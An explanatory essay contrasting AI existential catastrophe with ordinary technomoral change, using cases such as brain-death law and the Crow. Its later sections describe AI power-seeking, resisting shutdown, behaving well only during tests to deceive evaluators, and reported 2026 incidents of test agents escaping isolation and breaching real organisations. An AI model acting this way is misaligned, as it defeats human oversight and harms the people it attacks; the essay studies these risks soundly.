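# How an existential catastrophe from AI differs from ordinary ethical change

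## Two kinds of change

An existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) would be human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea comes from the study of risks to humanity as a whole, which also covers nuclear war, engineered disease and asteroids. Most of the harm new technology does falls far short of this. Technology changes moral and political life, sometimes for the worse, and people argue about the changes, live with them and often reverse them.

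Suppose several large employers buy the same AI software to screen job applications, and it ranks women below equally qualified men. Thousands of women lose jobs they should have had. Some of them suspect the software and sue. A court orders the vendor to hand over its records, newspapers report what is in them, and voters elect a legislature that makes vendors test their products for bias. The repair is slow and never complete, since an applicant who spent five years outside her profession does not get those years back. Still, the women the software wronged are alive to object, and the judges, reporters and voters who may come to agree with them are alive too.

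Now suppose that an AI system kills every human being. Nobody is left to sue, to hear the case, to change the law, or even to think that the killing was wrong.

The human structure survives in the hiring case. This structure consists of the people, institutions and practices through which humanity lives, judges its own conduct and repairs its mistakes. An ordinary ethical change is a change in values, norms or institutions that leaves people able to judge and revise it later. Philosophers call it technomoral change when a new technology causes it. An ordinary change can still do great harm. A society can adopt a cruel practice and keep it for a century, and the change is still ordinary if somebody can eventually see the cruelty and end it. An existential catastrophe removes that possibility, because nobody survives or because the survivors can never rebuild or regain influence over their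 future.

### The definitions of Bostrom and Ord

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part of this definition includes futures where people go on living, perhaps in great numbers, but can no longer achieve most of what was once possible for them.

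There can be a risk of a catastrophe that could never have happened. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know was impossible. Bostrom still counts this as an existential risk of its time, because the people who had to decide could not yet rule it out and could only act on what they knew. On this usage, calling AI an existential risk means that present knowledge leaves a real chance of catastrophe. That claim could be correct even if later research found that the danger had never existed.

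In 2013, Bostrom reworded the definition to refer to "premature" extinction and to the permanent and drastic destruction of the "potential for desirable future development". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains that "premature" matters because humanity will eventually go extinct anyway, if only when the universe runs down, and a species that had lasted as long as physics allowed would have suffered no catastrophe. The word "desirable" ties the definition to value, so a civilization could keep growing in technical power and still have lost its potential if nothing good could come of that growth any more. Bostrom had already included such futures in his 2002 paper as "whimpers", in which an advanced civilization drifts gradually and irrevocably away from the things people value.

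Toby Ord (2020), another Oxford philosopher, gives the shortest version in *The precipice*, where he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He leaves out extinction because it would also destroy that potential. He also leaves out the word "permanent", though he makes clear in his discussion that the loss must be permanent. Greaves judges Bostrom's later wording and Ord's to be essentially equivalent. The remaining disputes, such as the one over what "potential" means, concern borderline cases.

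One apparent difference is that Bostrom writes of Earth-originating intelligent life and Ord of humanity. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, "the beings who can examine the world and decide to do what is best", and that if humanity gives rise to new moral agents, the word "humanity" should cover them too. Bostrom likewise sees no necessary disaster in a species that evolves or re-engineers itself into something else. Both definitions therefore protect something close to the human structure, the capacity to judge and correct, more than they protect a biological species. An awkward consequence, which Greaves accepts, is that a takeover by another kind of being, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the newcomers have the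 intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. The definitions do not settle whether any AI system would meet that condition.

### Scope and severity

Bostrom's paper of 2002 also supplies a grid for sorting bad events. One axis is scope, the size of the group at risk, which may be personal, local or global. The other is intensity, which later versions call severity: how badly the event hits each member of the group. A harm is endurable if the group can recover from it or find ways of coping. It is terminal if it annihilates the group, or cripples it so that its members irreversibly lose most of their chance of the life they aspire to. For a single person, death is terminal, and so is a lifetime prison sentence. Three levels of scope and two of intensity make six cells, and existential risks fill the one that is both global and terminal. Without the personal row, four events fill the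 grid like this:

| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | The Black Death | A genocide that annihilates a people |
| **Global** | Thinning of the ozone layer | Human extinction |

The Black Death is hard to place. It may have killed a third of the people of Europe, about a tenth of everyone then alive, and it was terminal for those who died. But medieval Europe kept its towns, churches and courts, and its population grew back. The cell it belongs in therefore depends on which group one considers. Bostrom says the same of a conventional world war, from which humanity as a whole could recover but a persecuted minority might not.

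Unfair hiring software belongs in the local row and the endurable column. If every employer on earth bought it, it would move to the global row but stay in the endurable column.

In his 2013 version, Bostrom extended the scope axis to include time. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021), a survey of the arguments, describes the far end of this axis as "pan-generational", meaning that the harm reaches all or almost all future generations. Including time widens the gap between ozone loss and extinction, because ozone loss harms people for as long as the layer stays thin, while extinction prevents every later generation from existing.

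The grid also distinguishes existential catastrophes from the broader class of global catastrophes. A global catastrophe does serious damage to human well-being around the world. The 1918 influenza pandemic was one; it killed perhaps 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, and humanity recovered. According to Vold and Harris, a global catastrophic risk may be as severe as an existential one but narrower in scope, or as broad but less severe. Nuclear war is a borderline case. Today's arsenals could kill on an unprecedented scale, but experts think a nuclear war is fairly unlikely to cause extinction, partly because the explosions themselves probably wouldn't reach everyone. If extinction did follow, it would more likely happen afterwards, as land became uninhabitable and essential resources ran short.

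A disaster can be endurable in Bostrom's sense and still be terrible. His examples include a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade, which he calls extremely horrible. But he also writes that from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and plagues so far have been "mere ripples", and some readers find his scheme too forgiving. *Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that he sets the bar for an existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that mass suffering across the planet falls below it. The objection is strong if the grid is read as a ranking of what deserves attention, but weaker if the grid is used to sort events by whether anyone can recover from them.

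### Three endpoints

Extinction is only one outcome in the global and terminal cell. Ord names two others: unrecoverable collapse, which leaves people but no civilization, and unrecoverable dystopia, which locks civilization into a terrible form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a more recent paper on what would have to fail before AI could do harm of this kind, gives the endpoints as extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment.

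The two authors use "extinction" literally, to mean that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify. People live scattered over the globe, some depend far less than others on power grids and supply chains, and many could adapt if the institutions around them collapsed. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to name a mechanism that would reach these people as well. The authors class extinction as existential on the stated assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects, and they note that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the classification.

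Collapse means a large and lasting decline in the organization, technology and economic capacity that hold global civilization together. It becomes unrecoverable when the survivors permanently lose what they would need to restore enough of that capacity. A collapse may last for centuries and still be recoverable, so a failure to rebuild by a given date does not prove that rebuilding is impossible. Recovery requires a viable civilization of some kind, which need not have the present order of states and companies.

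Permanent disempowerment is the least familiar of the three, because it need not kill anyone. Humans might be numerous, healthy and rich, yet have permanently lost any real influence over where civilization is going. People already delegate decisions to doctors, pilots and software, which is harmless so long as they can take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki count humanity as disempowered only if it no longer has meaningful influence and has no realistic way of regaining it. This overlaps only partly with Ord's dystopia, which depends on how bad life is rather than on whether people can still change course. A permanent world dictatorship run by a few humans and enforced by AI plainly fits Ord's description. It is less clearly a case of disempowerment, since some humans are still in charge, and Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence would have to be spread among people for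 humanity to count as having it.

The number of deaths therefore doesn't measure how existential a catastrophe is. Humanity might be able to recover from a catastrophe that kills an enormous number of people but not from one that kills nobody.

These definitions put a burden on anyone who argues that AI threatens humanity's existence. To show that AI could cause severe disruption is to show something weaker than that it could bring about any of the endpoints, and evidence for the weaker claim does not carry over to the stronger one. Sienicki and Sienicki make the gap explicit with a piece of elementary probability. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization in which AI plays a part, let *E* be the arrival of at least one of the three endpoints, and let *Q* be the probability that humanity avoids all three once *C* has happened. Then

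$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

If, to take invented figures, the chance of the catastrophe is 20 per cent and humanity would still avoid every endpoint in 95 cases out of 100, the first term is 1 per cent. Proving that the catastrophe is likely does not establish *Q*, and in this example taking *Q* into account lowers the figure from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. The second term covers endpoints that arrive without such a catastrophe beforehand, as they would if people lost their influence gradually. An analyst who looks only for disasters omits that term, which amounts to setting it to zero without an argument.

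The question has become pressing because some experts now say that an irreversible outcome could be close. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported on 10 September that leading figures in the field supported a warning of human extinction by a researcher at Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Chivers also quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI in a way that is "catastrophic and irreversible". This is expert judgement, and Sienicki and Sienicki, writing a month later, caution that many of the scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, or on social conditions that may never arise. But the loss of control Christiano describes belongs in the terminal column, where, as Bostrom wrote in 2002,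 people get "no opportunity to learn from errors". If he is right about the timing, the courts, legislatures and voters who could correct the hiring software after it has done harm would soon have to deal with this danger before it happens.

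## How ordinary ethical change works

Most ethical changes begin long before a court or legislature acts. A new device or some other development lets people do something that their existing rules don't cover well. People who have to act are unsure what they owe one another, and they argue. If they agree, a new norm forms, and a profession, court or parliament writes it down. The written rule holds until something else unsettles it.

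Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, explains why people notice so little of their own morality until it fails. Following John Dewey, he holds that morality consists mostly of routines. A decent person doesn't deliberate about whether to kill an irritating colleague, and there would be something wrong with her if she did. People start to reflect only when a routine breaks down, and Swierstra reserves the word "ethics" for that reflection. "Cold" morality then becomes "hot" ethics, in which people dispute norms that everyone took for granted and can reinterpret or replace them. They may then settle into new routines, but Swierstra regards the outcome as always uncertain.

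A good host once offered guests a cigarette. Then doctors saw on X-rays what smoke did to lungs, and computers helped researchers link smoking to cancer. The same offer would now shock people. Hosts still care about their guests, but the norm reversed because they learned more about the consequences of smoking.

New abilities can also create new duties. Philosophers commonly accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A person who cannot swim, for example, has no duty to swim out to someone drowning. Swierstra adds that *can* sometimes implies *ought*. If the same person learns to swim, or has a boat at hand, they may well have a duty to attempt the rescue.

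Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) argue in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that broken routines don't fully explain why some changes are so disruptive. People sometimes change routines with no more trouble than someone who moves from the country to the city, and the mere possibility of a technology can cause an uproar before anyone has used it. They attribute the disruption to moral uncertainty, in which people don't know which values apply to a case and sometimes don't even know how to describe it. This is distressing, and people respond with what the paper calls moral inquiry, a shared search for concepts and rules that fit. Inquiry is more than controversy because it depends on a continuing conversation in which agreement remains possible, so two camps that only repeat fixed positions have stopped inquiring.

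In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) study what they call technomoral revolutions, radical changes in a society's morally significant practices, with technology playing a noteworthy part. They treat technology as one of several causes of each revolution, and they decline to judge whether the changes were improvements.

### Six mechanisms

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) describe six mechanisms by which technology changes moral beliefs and habits. The mechanisms fall into three domains: how people decide, relate to one another, and perceive the world.

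| Domain | What technology changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Which options people have | A ventilator keeps a body going after the brain has stopped working |
| Decisions | What an option costs | Contraception makes pregnancy from sex far less likely |
| Relationships | Whom people can relate to | Digital communication connects people who live far apart |
| Relationships | What people expect of each other | Email and smartphones make workers reachable at all hours |
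| Relationships | Who has power over whom | Cameras help states to watch citizens, and citizens to expose the police |
| Perception | What people notice and how they picture it | Ultrasound shows the foetus to its parents as a separate being |

A taboo can disappear when the behaviour it forbids becomes less risky. Danaher and Sætra cite some estimates that contraception cut the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from more than 85 per cent to below 5 per cent, and sex outside marriage became widely acceptable. Some unmarried couples who followed the new norm had children, because they used no contraception or it failed. As more unmarried people became parents, the stigma on that faded too. Few people would have predicted that contraception would have this effect.

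The same mechanism can work in opposite directions. Anonymity on social media makes it easier to be rude to strangers, while phone cameras make it harder for a girl from a strict religious community to rebel, because anyone nearby can record and share what she does. Sometimes people disagree about the direction. On one view, washing machines freed women to take jobs outside the home; on another, people came to expect cleaner clothes, and women did more washing. Danaher and Sætra leave the question open, since either way the machine changed what members of a household expected of one another.

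Some of these changes happen without legislation. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealers before and after customers could buy by internet and telephone. In the showroom, salespeople had nearly all the information, lied freely and pressed customers to sign that day. Once customers could compare prices and hang up, salespeople became more honest because lying no longer benefited them, not because anyone had persuaded them it was wrong.

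These mechanisms can add and remove values as well as rearrange existing ones. *Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) gives the example of sustainability, which people clearly articulated as a value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Birth outside marriage, by contrast, carried heavy moral weight in England until the early twentieth century and now arguably carries none.

Danaher and Sætra observe that adding an option, or making an existing one easier to choose, changes people's morality only if they are aware of it. Every mechanism therefore works through living people who notice something and reconsider their views. Even nuclear weapons appear in the taxonomy as an added option, which makes decisions in war harder for the people making them. A nuclear war that killed everyone would fall outside all six mechanisms.

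### From the ventilator to a new definition of death

The history of the mechanical ventilator shows the whole process by which a new device leads to a new law. Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors had little reason to ask whether a person died when the heart stopped or when the brain did, because each failure soon caused the other. *Defining Death Anew* explains that the brain dies without the blood that the heart and lungs supply, and the heart and lungs stop without stimulation from the brain. Artificial ventilation broke this link by keeping patients breathing without that stimulation.

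Doctors first used artificial ventilation on a large scale to treat polio. During the 1952 outbreak, a hospital in Copenhagen set up what historians usually count as the first intensive care unit, and according to *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain*, ventilation halved the death rate from the disease. But doctors soon found that they could also keep a body functioning long after its brain had failed. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher recalled that in 1955 "we had no language to describe" these patients. In 1959, after four years of thought, two French doctors, Mollaret and Goulon, named the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

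Even with a name for the condition, doctors had to decide whether to keep ventilating a patient who would never wake, and whether a flat electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording that shows no electrical activity in the brain, meant that the patient was dead. Surgeons had begun to transplant kidneys in the 1950s and accepted that they could take organs only from the dead, so they also needed to know whether a ventilated patient with no brain activity was dead.

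Nickel and colleagues trace the search for an answer. In 1957 anaesthetists turned to Pope Pius XII, who said that it was for the doctor, and especially the anaesthetist, to define death. One American newspaper took his statement to mean that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep such patients alive, while another took it to mean that they could withdraw artificial support. In 1966 doctors and other scholars at a Ciba Foundation symposium in London could not agree on whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing so merely to make transplants easier.

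The pressure on the old definition of death grew in December 1967, when Christiaan Barnard carried out the first human heart transplant in Cape Town. His donor was a young woman with a fatal head injury, and no country yet had a law on brain death. *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation* reports that Barnard invited the state's forensic pathologist into the operating theatre. The team turned off the ventilator, her heart stopped, and they waited until the monitor had shown no activity for five minutes. The medical examiner then pronounced her dead, and the surgeons opened her chest. This procedure followed the old definition exactly, but it left the heart they wanted to transplant without blood.

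Early in 1968 Henry Beecher persuaded the dean of Harvard Medical School to set up a committee on the problem. Its members had different concerns. Beecher cared mainly about what to do at the bedside of patients who would never wake. The neurologist Robert Schwab had studied how to tell the moment of death since at least 1941, when he took EEG readings from a patient in an emergency ward. Other members did not want the criteria to hinder transplant surgery. In August the committee published *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968). The first sentence gave its purpose as defining irreversible coma "as a new criterion for death". Its reasons included the burden such patients placed on their families, on hospitals and on other people who needed the beds.

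A doctor could carry out the tests in a ward. The patient had to show no awareness of anything, even pain, and could not move or breathe unaided. There also had to be no reflexes, so the pupils stayed wide and fixed, and the eyes did not move when a doctor turned the head or put ice water in the ear. A flat EEG confirmed the result.

The committee kept the rule that surgeons could take vital organs only from the dead, but it changed the definition of death. Some patients whom doctors would once have called alive now counted as dead.

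The law changed over the next decade and more. In 1981 a presidential commission recommended a model statute, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, so that a person could not be legally dead in one state and alive in another. The American Medical Association and the American Bar Association approved it. *What happens in the brain when we die?* credits the Harvard report with laying the foundation for the laws that now recognise brain death in all 50 states. At least 83 countries have protocols for determining it, according to *Death pluralism*. But the American statute referred only to "accepted medical standards" and named no tests. Neurologists had to specify them in guidelines, issued in 1995 and revised in 2010 and 2023, according to *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death*.

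Critics have accused the committee of thinking too much about the supply of organs and too little about what death is. In Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog points out that the committee could confidently diagnose that a patient would never wake up. Calling that patient dead is a further step, which he finds less than intuitive. De Georgia, in *History of brain death as death*, likewise finds that brain death is widely accepted around the world but that many controversies remain unsettled. So most of the world's doctors work with a norm whose justification is still disputed, and they can go on doing so because the dispute is still open and they can change the norm again.

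### Neurath's ship

In a 1932 paper, the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never bring it into dry dock. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later made the image famous, and readers now usually picture the sailors replacing the ship plank by plank. Neurath was writing about science, but the comparison suits morality at least as well. A sailor who removes a rotten plank has to stand on another one, so the crew can replace every plank over time but not all at once.

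The doctors of 1968 questioned the meaning of death in this way, while relying on the rule that surgeons may not take a heart from a living person. A later generation could question that rule too, on the basis of other beliefs.

Ordinary ethical change depends on living people. They notice that a norm has gone wrong, usually because it is hurting them or because they have to act and don't know how, and only they can replace it. They also need to remember how to repair norms and what those norms are for, because other resources can't make up for that knowledge. Schwab's committee could draw on more than two decades of EEG research, and its critics could compare the new definition of death with the old one because they still knew the old one.

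The freedom to object matters because the people who discover a problem are often not the ones in charge. The women rejected by biased hiring software knew before anyone else that something was wrong, but their knowledge would have been useless if nobody had let them complain. Repairs also have to outpace the damage. The Harvard report came sixteen years after the Copenhagen outbreak, and the model statute took another thirteen. American medicine could withstand the delay because hospitals kept treating patients in the meantime and families managed as best they could.

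Finally, enough institutions have to work for somebody to turn a conclusion into a rule, though not all of them have to. The pope declined to answer and the London symposium ended without agreement, but a medical school, a journal, two professional associations and the state legislatures could still take the matter further.

These conditions come in degrees, and people who have lost some of them can sometimes use the others to get them back. Citizens who lived under a dictatorship have restored free speech because they remembered having it. Courts that collapsed in a war have reopened. The first condition, human survival, is different because memory, freedom, time and institutions cannot bring humanity back once it has died out. Whether AI could wear down the other conditions while leaving people alive is a separate question.

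Neurath's sailors all want to stay afloat, but a real society usually includes people who profit from a bad practice and will fight to keep it. The image also doesn't specify how much of the ship the crew can lose before they have nothing left to stand on.

### The Crow after the buffalo

The philosopher Jonathan Lear (2006) discusses a case of this extreme kind in *Radical Hope*. The Crow lived on the northern plains of what is now the United States, where they hunted buffalo and fought the Sioux and other peoples for the land. By the mid-1880s, hunters had nearly exterminated the herds, and the United States had confined the Crow to a reservation and forbidden them to make war on other tribes. Near the end of his life, their chief, Plenty Coups, told his story to the writer Frank Linderman. He said that when the buffalo went away, the hearts of his people fell to the ground, and "after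 this nothing happened." He would not continue the story past that point.

Things did happen on the reservation, where people ate, married and quarrelled, so Lear asks what else the sentence could mean. A Crow warrior won honour by counting coups, acts of daring such as striking an armed enemy or planting a coup-stick in the ground during a battle and refusing to retreat past it. Once there were no more battles, a man could still push a stick into the earth, but nothing he did with it could count as a coup. Much else in Crow life lost its meaning in the same way. Children had been raised to be brave in war, and even cooking a meal had partly been a way of getting people ready to hunt and fight. People in an ordinary moral dispute disagree about which acts are brave, whereas the Crow had lost the acts to which their idea of bravery applied. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman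 that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

Lear wants to show that a way of life can stop making sense while the people who lived it are still alive. He does not claim to know what every Crow felt, and he allows that Plenty Coups may only have been describing grief.

In Lear's account, the survivors' response began with a dream Plenty Coups had as a boy. In it, the buffalo disappeared and strange spotted cattle took their place. A storm then knocked down every tree in a forest except the home of the chickadee, a bird that listens to others and learns from them. The elders took this to mean that white people would overrun the country and that the Crow might keep their land if they too listened and learned. Lear calls the attitude Plenty Coups drew from the dream radical hope, which is the hope that something good will come even though one does not yet have the concepts to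 say what it will be. In Neurath's terms, the interpretation of dreams was the plank that still held, and the Crow stood on it to prepare for the loss of most of the others.

The Crow sided with the United States against the Sioux. Plenty Coups farmed, urged young people to go to school, and went to Washington to argue against opening the reservation to settlers. The Crow lost most of their territory but kept part of it, including mountains that mattered to them. In 1921, at the burial of the Unknown Soldier near Washington, Plenty Coups laid down his war bonnet and coup-stick. In about 1875, the Crow had stopped holding the Sun Dance, a ceremony in which they prayed for success in war. They took up a Sun Dance again in 1941, after learning it from the Shoshone, another people of the region.

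None of this would have happened without survivors, but survivors alone might not have been enough. The outside world had done most of the damage, but it also provided much of what the Crow used to rebuild. They could raise cattle, attend schools and send a delegation to lobby Congress, though on unequal terms. A neighbouring people had also kept a ceremony alive through the decades when the Crow did without it. If all of humanity suffered such a loss at once, it would have no neighbours to learn from.

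The Crow may have repaired their way of life, or they may have built a different one on the same land. Nobody counts coups in the old sense any more, and no reform will change that. Although "ordinary" is otherwise a poor word for their loss, it counts as ordinary ethical change only because Crow people are still there to judge what others did to them and to decide what to do now.

### Slow and reversed reforms

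History only weakly supports an optimistic reading of Neurath, in which a society with people, memory, free speech, time and institutions eventually corrects its moral mistakes. In the fourth century the bishop Gregory of Nyssa attacked the idea that one human being could own another. Christians continued to own slaves for about fifteen hundred years, and Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888.

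A bad practice may end for reasons other than the arguments against it. Hopster and colleagues give the example of duelling, which aristocratic men in early modern Europe used to defend their honour. Even when duels were most popular, many people argued against them on moral grounds, but gentlemen kept fighting them. The practice died out in Britain by the middle of the nineteenth century. Hopster and colleagues build on the account of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, according to whom the aristocracy was by then losing its standing and businessmen and tradesmen had also taken up duelling, so a duel no longer did much for a gentleman's honour. Hopster and colleagues suggest that pistols helped the custom spread down the social scale. If so, a better weapon did more to end duelling than centuries of good arguments, and the case gives little reason to trust that people will find their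 moral mistakes through ordinary ethical change.

Reforms can also be undone. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon brought it back in 1802. After the American Civil War, black men in the South voted and held office. From 1890 the Southern states rewrote their constitutions to stop them from voting, using devices such as literacy tests, and most black Southerners could not vote freely until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Working institutions entrench bad norms as efficiently as good ones. In the South, conventions drafted the new constitutions, officials enforced them and courts let them stand. The drafters would have said that they were correcting an error.

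So these cases are consistent with the claim that the conditions of repair keep repair possible, but not with the stronger claim that they bring it about. The Fifteenth Amendment promised black men the vote in 1870. The Southern states could not delete it, and three generations later people who knew what it promised were still there to demand that Congress enforce it. A state that could erase the promise and silence everyone who remembered it might have locked in its values permanently.

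Even when repair remains possible, it can come too late for most of the people who needed it. Former slaves in Saint-Domingue defeated Napoleon's army and founded Haiti, but those in Guadeloupe lost, and France re-enslaved them in 1802. France did not free the slaves there until 1848, by which time most of the people it had re-enslaved were dead.

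## How AI could end or permanently disempower humanity

Oppressive governments have always depended on people who could refuse an order, desert or change their minds. Napoleon needed soldiers to re-enslave the people of Guadeloupe, and the Southern states needed registrars, judges and sheriffs to keep black citizens from voting. Advanced AI might remove the need for such people. It might also kill everyone, or do damage that the survivors could never repair.

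Researchers describe several ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive route, a single abrupt event causes it, such as AI systems seizing power. In the accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as institutions depend less and less on their labour, money and consent, which can happen without a seizure of power or a shock.

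### The decisive route

The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument in six premises about the period up to 2070. They reduce to five steps:

1. People build and use AI systems that can outplan them.
2. Some of these systems have goals that differ from what people want.
3. Those goals give the systems reasons to gain power over people.
4. People fail to stop them.
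5. The loss is permanent.

An AI system has a "goal" in this sense if it makes plans and acts on them to bring about some outcome. It need not be conscious or feel hostility.

Carlsmith worries about systems that combine three abilities. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they model the world accurately enough to represent what they could do with more power. An older version of the argument relied on an intelligence explosion, which Vold and Harris trace to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good reasoned that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. But Yoshua Bengio has speculated that every form of intelligence may hit a "wall-of-complexity",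 and David Chalmers has pointed out that a system might lack the resources for its next upgrade. These doubts don't undermine Carlsmith's argument, because it doesn't depend on an explosion, only on capable systems that people choose to use.

He thinks people would choose to use AI systems even if they knew the danger. Suppose scientists had bred chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and win elections, but liable to seize power if they got the chance. During a pandemic, the pressure to consult them would be enormous, and a politician who refused their help would lose to one who accepted it.

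The second step starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a system's intelligence and its goals are logically independent. In his example, a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking, has the sole goal of making paperclips. The thesis proves very little by itself. The classic argument, as Vold and Harris set it out, concludes only that people *could* build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. To argue that the danger is likely, Carlsmith adds a claim he finds plausible but not certain, that it will be much harder to build a system that never seeks power in unintended ways than to build one that sometimes would but looks good enough to deploy. Developers can only reward behaviour they can see, so penalising a system for lying may only train it to avoid the lies they would detect. Anyone who expects training to instil the intended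 goals reliably will reject the argument at this step.

The third step depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not finish the proof if they did. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that whether a system behaves this way depends on its design and the limits people set, so a capable AI would not necessarily seek power. One that did would be a new kind of hazard because it could work against the people trying to contain it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

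People may still be able to stop a power-seeking system. A laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, though it would have much more trouble with one that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith thinks human efforts might well succeed. Defenders would have AI tools of their own, several power-seeking systems might obstruct one another, and a system that plans better than any human might still be unable to overcome organised opposition.

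Humans could lose control of their future without any single AI ruling the world. No single human rules it today, yet chimpanzees have no say in their future. Many AI systems could compete among themselves and still leave humans in the chimpanzees' position.

### How the steps multiply

The probability of the whole argument is the product of the probabilities of its steps, provided that the estimate for each step assumes that the earlier ones have already happened:

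$$P(\text{all five}) = P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2)\times P(4\mid 1,2,3)\times P(5\mid 1,2,3,4)$$

The vertical bar means "given". As an invented example, suppose the first step has a probability of 80 per cent, the next three 50 per cent each, and the last 90 per cent. The probability of all five steps is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, or 9 per cent. Someone could therefore think every step is at least as likely as not and still think the catastrophe is unlikely.

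Estimating each step in isolation gives the wrong total if the same unknown fact affects several of them. Suppose that AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to steer, and that each of the three middle steps has a probability of 90 per cent if they are hard to steer and 10 per cent if they are easy. Each step still has an average probability of 50 per cent, but the probability that all three happen is (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2, or about 36 per cent, instead of 12.5 per cent. The total therefore rises from 9 per cent to 26 per cent.

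The multiplication rule still holds. An analyst who assumes that some systems end up with the wrong goals should conclude that AI is probably hard to steer, and so raise her estimates for the third and fourth steps to 82 and 89 per cent. Multiplying the estimates for all the steps again gives 26 per cent.

The total probability can also fall when one step affects another. If the first attempts by AI systems to gain power frighten people into acting, the probability that people fail to stop them might drop from 50 per cent to 20, which would lower the original total from 9 per cent to 3.6. Carlsmith states each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and his total was about 5 per cent in 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later. Any such figure covers only one route to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki object to a single formula for all AI risk because a catastrophe that begins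 with human misuse, for example, involves different steps.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI systems will gain so much power before people can respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though they transformed society. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the diffusion of those products through society. A language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Diffusion takes longer because people have to change how they work, and it is slowest where a mistake could kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people would trust a system with important jobs only after it had proved itself in minor ones, and that a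 system with judgment poor enough to turn the planet into paperclips would have failed at those minor jobs first.

On this view, society can deal with AI through ordinary ethical change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that policymakers will have to react quickly to effects nobody can foresee. They call the policies that make this possible "resilience".

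*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields and that test scores don't always measure usefulness, but objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Part of this dispute is about the word "normal", which the companion guide says was never meant to trivialise the task of adapting. The guide adds that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

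Carlsmith argues that an AI system that could pursue its goals better once deployed has a reason to behave well during tests. A good record in minor jobs is therefore weaker evidence that such a system is safe than good trial results are for a new drug, which cannot act differently because it is being tested. Deception would also be harder to detect in a system much cleverer than the people testing it.

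Slow diffusion also gives no protection against a system that does harm while its developer is still testing it.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

Several incidents in 2026 happened during tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the best known in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during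 cybersecurity tests*.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates several of Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims, for example that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. The incidents support some of the five steps much better than others.

These cases are good evidence that AI agents can carry out long plans together and do real damage. But a successful break-in does not show that they could outperform the best humans at the tasks Carlsmith lists, such as military strategy or persuasion. Nothing in these cases suggests that the agents could have outplanned a government that was trying to stop them.

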